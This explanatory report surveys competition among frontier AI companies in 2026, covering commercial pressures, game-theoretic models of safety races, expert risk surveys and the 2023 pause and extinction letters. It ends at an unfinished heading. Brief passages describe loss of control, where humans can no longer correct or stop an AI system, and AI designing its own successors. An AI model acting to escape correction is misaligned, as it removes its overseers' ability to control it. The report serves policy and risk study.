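# What major AI companies say about racing, risk and the speed of deployment

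## What does it mean to say that AI companies are racing?

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, investors and researchers, and to reach technical milestones first. The competition intensified after November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and larger technology companies hurried to respond. Politicians, journalists and some of the companies' staff call this a race. They disagree about whether it is dangerous, and often about what the winner would gain.

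A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant providers of the general models on which other firms build applications. Google's lab is called Google DeepMind. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI researchers. Meta, which owns Facebook, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large models. SpaceXAI was founded in 2023 as xAI. Microsoft, IBM and the chip maker Nvidia have a stake in the race mainly because they sell related products and services.

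Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) that AI companies avoid the word "race" in public. Siegler used it anyway, and listed several things they race for, including talent, the best models and the best test scores. Most public arguments involve three meanings of the word: competition for customers and investment, competition to build the most capable model first, and competition between states for power.

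### Competition for customers and investment

The companies are plainly racing in the ordinary commercial sense. Sharp (2026), in *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*, put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year in early December 2026, after two months without growth. OpenAI had committed to spending about $750 billion on data centers and computing by 2030. These figures come from an investment newsletter that drew its revenue chart with ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to the scale of the sums. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026 and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. PBS reported that both companies were losing money while they competed for business customers.

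A company can compete for customers without having the best model, because cheap and expensive models can both find buyers. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compared list prices in July 2026 for a million output tokens, the word fragments that models produce. Meta charged $4.25 for its Muse Spark 1.1, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Mythos 5.

### Competition to build the most capable model first

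Here the prize is a technical threshold, and the one people most often name is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A higher threshold is superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

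Being first might matter more in AI than in most industries because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If better AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one. The same process worries people who fear a loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that the industry might be approaching a point where AI systems can design their own successors. They called this "full recursive self-improvement" (Quartz, 2026).

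In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about AI development are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. Such an actor gives priority to avoiding anything that would slow its own work and to slowing its competitors. The two philosophers add that a race needs a finish line, which is why "there is no GDP race". Their finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can dominate everyone else. Without such an advantage, the losers may catch up in time, and losing is much less frightening. On this strict definition, they did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025.

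The definition is useful for arguments about national strategy, but it depends heavily on motive. Suppose a lab trains its next model as fast as it can only because it fears losing customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call that racing to AGI, but the lab's safety staff would have no more time than if it were. In practice the commercial and technical motives are hard to separate. According to Time, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that if the company could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company".

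### Competition between states

When American politicians speak of "the AI race", they usually mean the United States against China, but winning that race can mean different things. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes officials under President Biden who feared above all that China would reach AGI first. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, instead defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes military victory, which favors guarding the best systems closely, from economic victory, which resembles a contest over oil.

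How a government defines winning the race affects which companies gain. A government that wants to reach AGI first has reason to restrict exports of advanced chips, as Anthropic has urged, while one that wants the world to run on American products has reason to sell those chips widely, as Nvidia has urged. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American policymakers also invoke a race with China to justify light regulation at home. A company that says "we must win the race" may therefore be describing its market or its research goals, or arguing for light regulation.

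### Speed of development and speed of deployment

Deployment means putting a trained model into use by customers or the public, and it can move at a different speed from development. In late July 2026, for example, OpenAI's development was ahead of its deployment. It had an unreleased model family called Astra, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that the company credited an internal version with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. Deployment can also advance while development stops. A company could stop training new models tomorrow and spend years fitting its existing ones into banks and hospitals.

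Much of the apparent disagreement between companies comes from mixing up development and deployment. IBM argues mostly about deployment, and wants businesses to use existing AI sooner. Anthropic's recent warnings concern development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." A person could agree with both IBM and Anthropic. According to NPR (2026), OpenAI's August 2026 announcement also concerned the development of its most advanced models.

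The distinction between the speed of development and the speed of deployment also affects which rules would address which danger. A law that required tests only before public release would not cover a lab's use of an unreleased model to write the code for its next one. But the timing of release matters a great deal for dangers such as fraud or bad medical advice. The two speeds are still connected, because sales of deployed models help pay for further development.

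Earlier disputes in the industry were often about how quickly to release frontier models. Axios attributes both Anthropic's founding and the 2023 fight on OpenAI's board partly to such disagreements.

### Terms in the argument about safety

A race to the bottom is competition in which each company cuts safety work because its rivals might. Anthropic uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which companies copy one another's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) clarifies that the phrase does not mean a plan to build safe AI before anyone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei gives the example of new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice. They are asked to tell the companies they turned down why, and Amodei writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but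 outsiders could test it by looking at which practices spread and when.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November 2026, so it is inaccurate to report that Anthropic wants to "stop AI".

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. This access is meant to let someone other than the company see what its published reports leave out.

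An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, are published for anyone to download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A company cannot recall them once it has published them, so open release is a safety question as well as a business one. Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one firm in it, shapes rules for its own benefit. Critics accuse companies that ask for regulation of this, arguing that large firms can afford to comply with rules that would put small ones out of business.

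### The companies and their commercial interests in December 2026

| Company | Main products | Trains frontier models? | Releases open weights? | Likely effect of slower frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and paid access to its models | Yes | A few; its leading models are closed | Less pressure to outspend rivals, but slower sales growth would make its data center commitments harder to meet |
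| Anthropic | Claude, largely for businesses and programmers | Yes | No | Might preserve its commercial lead; might also make its shares harder to sell |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, Gemini | Yes | Smaller models only | Advertising income would cushion it; cloud growth could suffer |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing | Trains its own models, but also relies on partners' frontier models | Smaller models | Could keep selling existing AI inside its software; cloud growth could suffer |
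| Meta | Advertising, and access to its Muse models | Trains large models, behind the three leaders | Yes for its older Llama models; it sells access to Muse | Could catch up if only the leaders slowed; could be stuck behind them if everyone did |
| IBM | Business software and consulting | No | Yes | Little direct loss; slower adoption by businesses would hurt it more |
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | No, though it trains smaller models | Yes | A direct loss, if labs bought fewer chips |
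| SpaceXAI | The Grok chatbot and computing capacity | Trains large models, behind the three leaders | Some older models | Similar to Meta's; it can also rent out data centers |

Competitors in one market are often suppliers or investors in another. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, by Transformer's count. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reported that Musk's company was handing Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centers, to Anthropic because it could not use the capacity itself. Cloud sellers such as Microsoft and Google can profit whichever lab is ahead. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, this is because developers need ever more computing power to train their models and answer each query, and most of them have to buy it from a cloud company. Nvidia supplies data center chips, and has sold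 more than $50 billion of them in a single quarter.

Commercial interests also help to explain the companies' views on openness. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led a public letter in support of open-weight AI. OpenAI joined after a short delay and Anthropic did not sign, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nvidia gains when more organizations run their own models, since they need chips to do it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives undercut it. Each company's safety argument suits its business, though this does not show that the argument is wrong.

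It is harder to say who would gain from a slowdown. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were trying to catch up. Whether it did would depend on the terms. Equal limits on every developer would tend to preserve the current ranking, while limits on the leaders alone would help the companies behind them. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) saw a different commercial motive and suggested that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. In *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, Hornstein wrote that it was uncertain how Anthropic and OpenAI's pledges would affect their planned share offerings.

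### How much weight a statement can bear

A company policy, such as a safety framework, usually deserves the most weight as a guide to what the company will do, because it sets conditions that outsiders can compare with the company's conduct. But the company writes the policy, can rewrite it, and often reports on its own compliance. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's lengthy risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

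A chief executive's personal post can mix commitments, proposals for other people and advocacy within a few paragraphs. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and by November the company had begun working with some, so that commitment could be checked against what the company did. The essays' proposals for legislation bind nobody. How far a post represents the company's position also depends on how much power its author has there. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so his essays are a better guide to its direction than an ordinary executive's would be.

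Letters signed by employees show what the signers are willing to say in public, but do not commit their employers. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 staff of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. On the same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's case for spreading powerful AI widely. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. Despite that headline, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signers personally wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum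 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Evidence to a legislature goes on the record, and in the United States a witness who knowingly lies about a material fact commits a crime, which gives factual claims some weight. Predictions carry less, because a witness can't be prosecuted for a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, a prediction that also served Meta's interests. Private briefings don't even leave a public record. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

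Leaked memos are written for an audience, even when they seem unguarded. In 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, wrote to employees that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. The memo is good evidence of how OpenAI's commercial side wanted its staff to see a competitor, but of little use for judging Anthropic. Because Dresser was rallying employees in a contest for business customers, it also doesn't establish what OpenAI's researchers thought about the risks.

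## How can competition push a company into risks it would rather avoid?

Managers who sincerely prefer caution may still choose speed if they expect a less cautious rival to take their customers. Economists study this problem with small mathematical models in which each firm does what serves it best, given what the others do. These models can show when a company would benefit from cutting its safety work, and how much would have to change before it no longer would. They can't show whether a particular AI company has made such cuts.

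### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 units. Each chooses to develop its product carefully or fast. If they choose the same, each gets 50. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one goes fast and 10% if both do. A disaster costs each firm 200, whichever caused it.

A firm's expected payoff is its market share minus the chance of disaster times 200. If both are careful, each expects 50 − (0.02 × 200) = 46. If only one goes fast, it expects 80 − (0.06 × 200) = 68, and the careful firm expects 20 − 12 = 8. If both go fast, each expects 50 − (0.10 × 200) = 30.

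| The firm's own expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 46 | 8 |
| Firm goes fast | 68 | 30 |

If its rival is careful, a firm expects 68 from going fast and 46 from being careful. If its rival goes fast, the firm expects 30 from going fast and 8 from being careful. Going fast is better by 22 in both cases, so both firms go fast and expect 30 each, although each would have expected 46 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful would not solve it, because each firm would still gain 22 by breaking the promise.

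Going fast wins the firm an extra 30 of the market but raises the chance of losing 200 by four percentage points, an expected loss of 8, so the firm's net expected gain is 22. The market is still worth 100, so the 30 comes entirely from the rival.

### How large a loss would make care pay?

If L is the firm's own loss in a disaster, going fast gains the firm 30 and costs it 0.04 × L. Being careful is therefore more profitable only if L is more than 750, which is seven and a half times the value of the whole market. A firm with few other assets would go bankrupt long before it had paid 750, and its owners would lose only what they had invested.

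Now suppose a disaster costs society 10,000 in total, including the firms' own losses. Each decision to go fast then adds 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 of expected harm. The firm that decides bears 8 of this, or 2%. Its rival bears another 8, and everyone else bears 384. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. Even if the two firms made a deal and kept it, they would have no commercial reason to take the 384 into account.

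The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes the same mismatch. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace. One of its examples is people using an AI system to make sexual images of someone who didn't consent and isn't the company's customer. The report adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

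### Racing to the precipice

An early formal model of the AI race came from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Their model has four main ingredients:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety precautions the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
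- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

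When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ is at least *en*. A large µ makes the race safer because skill then decides the winner, and cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances.

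Armstrong and colleagues give similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting µ to 1 produces these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
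| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in winning the race, is high. Only weak teams then gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has reason to drop its precautions. But when enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than for each to know only its own, as the lower half of the table shows.

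These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond if a rival speeds up. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, so a disaster is equally bad for all of them.

A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the finding about the number of competitors. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and with more firms in the race, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so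 it may as well try to win. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes the race safer, because they can do more safety work.

### When a firm would slow down if its rival did

In the two-firm example, going fast adds four points of risk whatever the rival does, which may not be true of AI. If the danger comes from the most advanced system in existence, the first firm to build such a system creates most of the risk, and a second firm adds little.

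In another version of this example, the chance of disaster is 2% if both firms are careful, 8% if one goes fast and 10% if both do, and each firm loses 1,000 in a disaster. If its rival is careful, a firm expects 30 from being careful and 0 from going fast. If its rival goes fast, it expects −60 from being careful and −50 from going fast. Each firm now does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

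*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to superintelligence. It assumes that each side chooses whether to build superintelligence, and that whoever builds it first either wins or destroys everyone. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is low and a stag hunt when it is high. The switch comes at a 10% chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50% if the two are equally large. In a stag hunt, neither side gains by cheating on an agreement to hold back if it is sure the other is complying, so verification matters more than punishment.

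At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, opens with this exchange. It models two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. In the model, when the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

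Whether the firms stop in time depends on what they can see and whether they trust each other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and follow. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Distrust can have the same effect, because a firm that thinks its rival is probably too reckless ever to stop has little reason to stop itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

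### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

A company can also slow down for a while and then speed up again, which is closer to what Amodei means by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh studied this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026). In their model, two firms can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. If it goes above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk does not fall as the firm gets further ahead of safety.

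A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The danger enters through the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold exactly as unattractive as it really is. There are three possibilities:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't keep up permanent pacing.
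- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can last.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last and constant racing can't.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with an example where α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

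Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2. A pacing firm then moves at nine tenths of full speed, so it would gain little by racing. Patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that come late in a race. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leading firm does better to keep racing, because it would lose a lot of growth by slowing down and would still be in danger.

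Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, six months after building it. If *g* is 0.5, a firm that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone could respond. In the middle case, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing may last only if the delay is short enough. They suggest embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before deployment.

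Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because in their 2013 model a team learns how close its rivals are, chooses its precautions once and cannot respond later. In the later model firms can keep adjusting, so each knows that if it speeds up, the other will notice and speed up too. That gives both a reason to hold back. AI companies release models every few months and watch one another closely, so the later model is the better guide to whether openness would help them.

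Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to other people would find it easier to pace themselves.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

A racing firm can take business from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure each of these bad incentives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Labs that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

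Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. The answer is in terms of cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of disaster added together. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25% because the lab prefers to earn its money sooner
- 0.50% because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates
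- 7.5% because a delay hurts its chance of winning the prize

If a common rule set the same research share for all three labs, and they chose that share to maximize joint profits, they would accept the delay for just 0.25%. No lab would gain or lose a place in the race, and together they would take the whole hazard into account. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6%.

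The share of that gap due to the prize depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with and on which incentive Gan removes first, because each incentive makes the other worse.

| | Main scenario | Lower-risk scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap due to the prize, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the prize, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
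| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, as they do in that example. The 7.5% is therefore the value needed to explain a speed that Gan had assumed. With a contest half as strong, the labs would spend only 8% on research and the risk would be 49%. The common rule is also far more drastic than most calls for pacing, since it leaves 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

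Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful than the exact sizes of the effects. They suggest that one lab slowing down alone would help, but much less than a rule for everyone. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety gain it would get if all three labs complied. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment by one firm should lead its rivals to slow down.

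Requiring more safety work has a similar limit. When every lab in Gan's model raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. If labs published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Real open releases come late and leave things out, so they would slow the labs less.

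### How experts rate the danger

The models start from assumed risks, and there is little data to replace those assumptions. One alternative is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own.

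The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

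That drop was among the largest for any risk, which may mean the experts think racing is relatively easy to restrain. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks that start with high ratings have further to fall.

The 16.6% measures how worried the experts were. They rated only the subjects they knew, which may be the ones that worry them most, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. And a $100 billion loss is much less severe than human extinction, so the figure is weak evidence about the disasters in the models.

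### What the models leave out

Speed can do good as well as harm. In the two-firm example, it only moves customers from one firm to the other, and Gan leaves out the benefits to consumers. If each decision to go fast brought society a benefit of more than 400, for instance by speeding up medical research, it would be worth the expected harm. People who favor fast deployment often have such benefits in mind, and the models can't be used to tell whether they are right.

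These models also assume that firms agree about the risk, while real companies disagree about it. If a firm thinks going fast adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, instead of four, caution is the better choice only if the firm would lose more than 3,000 in a disaster. Two companies with the same values and finances could therefore make opposite decisions.

In most of the models, a disaster strikes every firm at once. That assumption fits a loss of control over AI better than a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company game in which unsafe development earns more in every round, whatever the rival does. The only drawback of unsafe development is a risk to the company itself, which builds up over time. When the risk falls only on the company that takes it, a careful firm has an extra reason to be patient, because it may gain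 the customers of a reckless one.

### What pushes companies toward care

Companies do have reasons to be careful, and the two-firm example gives a sense of how strong those reasons would have to be.

Liability raises what a firm loses in a disaster. In the example, it would have to raise the loss from 200 to more than 750. That is still under a tenth of the harm to society, so liability could be enough without making the firm pay for all of it. But victims would have to prove who caused the harm, and the firm would have to be able to pay. Zuckerberg's claim that liability gives companies enough reason to be careful is therefore more plausible for ordinary product failures than for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem, because the firm would pay for its risk in advance. An insurer that covered the full 10,000 would have to charge a fast firm about 400 more than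 a careful one, far more than the 30 a firm gains from speed. But the insurer would need a way to estimate the risk and enough money to survive the disaster. One expert in the Saeri and colleagues study suggested that developers could form a jointly owned insurance company and police one another through it.

Customers who want reliable products reduce the reward for speed. If a lone fast firm won only 55 of the market instead of 80, it would expect 43 after the cost of disaster, less than the 46 it gets from care. Speed pays better only if the firm wins more than 58. Customers can discourage speed when they notice that a product is unreliable, as a bank does when software gives wrong answers or leaks its data. They can't easily notice a small chance of catastrophe, and they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

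Recruitment works in a similar way. If going fast drove away staff worth more than 22 to the firm, the firm would do better by being careful. Anthropic's idea of a race to the top relies partly on this effect. It is most likely to work where a few researchers are very hard to replace and can see directly how their employer treats safety. It would fail if those researchers cared more about working on the most capable models.

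Fear of regulation is harder to assess. Another expert comment was that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because the public and regulators would turn against them. A backlash against the whole industry would add to each firm's loss in a disaster, but in the example it would have to add more than 550 to change a firm's choice. Careful firms would suffer from the backlash too, so each firm would still be tempted to leave the caution to others.

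Actual regulation can work with much smaller fines, because it can penalize the risky choice without waiting for a disaster. If a firm were sure to be fined for going fast, a fine of just over 22 would make being careful the better choice. If inspectors caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 44. The firms might welcome such a law. Each expects 46 when both are careful and 30 when both go fast, so each would gain from a rule that kept both careful, as long as following it cost less than 16. Bueno de Mesquita offers this as one explanation for why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. This motive is self-interested, but it differs from regulatory capture because the rule would help every firm in the race, not only the largest.

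## Which companies say AI could threaten human survival?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Two of Microsoft's most senior technologists signed a statement to the same effect in 2023. The leaders of Meta and IBM did not sign it, and Meta's best-known scientist spent years arguing that the fear was mistaken.

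Researchers call extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, an existential risk. People's views on how fast AI should advance depend heavily on how large they think this risk is. About 8 billion people are alive, so if delaying advanced AI by a year cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save an expected 80 million lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so that is more than AI could save in the same year by preventing every death. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero sees only what would be lost by delaying.

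### The two public letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" the leading developers might need to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signers replied, "That point is now." By the institute's count, more than 31,000 people eventually signed.

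The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on May 30. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a pause or any other measure.

The table shows the leaders and senior researchers who signed. For the pause letter it uses the institute's own selection of prominent signers.

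| Company | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist), Mira Murati (chief technology officer), co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba |
| Google and Google DeepMind | DeepMind research scientists Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind's chief executive), Shane Legg (its co-founder), Lila Ibrahim (its chief operating officer), James Manyika (a Google senior vice president) |
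| Anthropic | None | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish |
| Microsoft | None | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
| Meta | None | No leaders; one AI research scientist and one marketing science director |
| IBM | Grady Booch (IBM Fellow) | No leaders; one research scientist and one senior technical employee |

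Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Arvind Krishna of IBM appear on neither list. Musk signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Two other co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the extinction statement, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then headed the start-up Inflection AI and joined Microsoft in 2024.

Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suggested that the later statement was attractive to sign because it emphasized the power of the technology without asking the companies to do anything that would limit their options. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was short because a longer text would have given people small details to object to. Both explanations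 can be true, and under either one, readers can infer very little from a signature about how fast the signer wanted to develop AI.

Signing the pause letter is also weak evidence that someone believes AI could cause human extinction, because the letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Booch, who signed it, had given a talk in 2016 called "Don't fear superintelligent AI".

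Engineers from Google and Meta signed the pause letter, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). But the Center for Data Innovation, an industry group with funding from Google, published a rebuttal warning that a pause would let China gain an advantage.

### Yann LeCun's case against the fear

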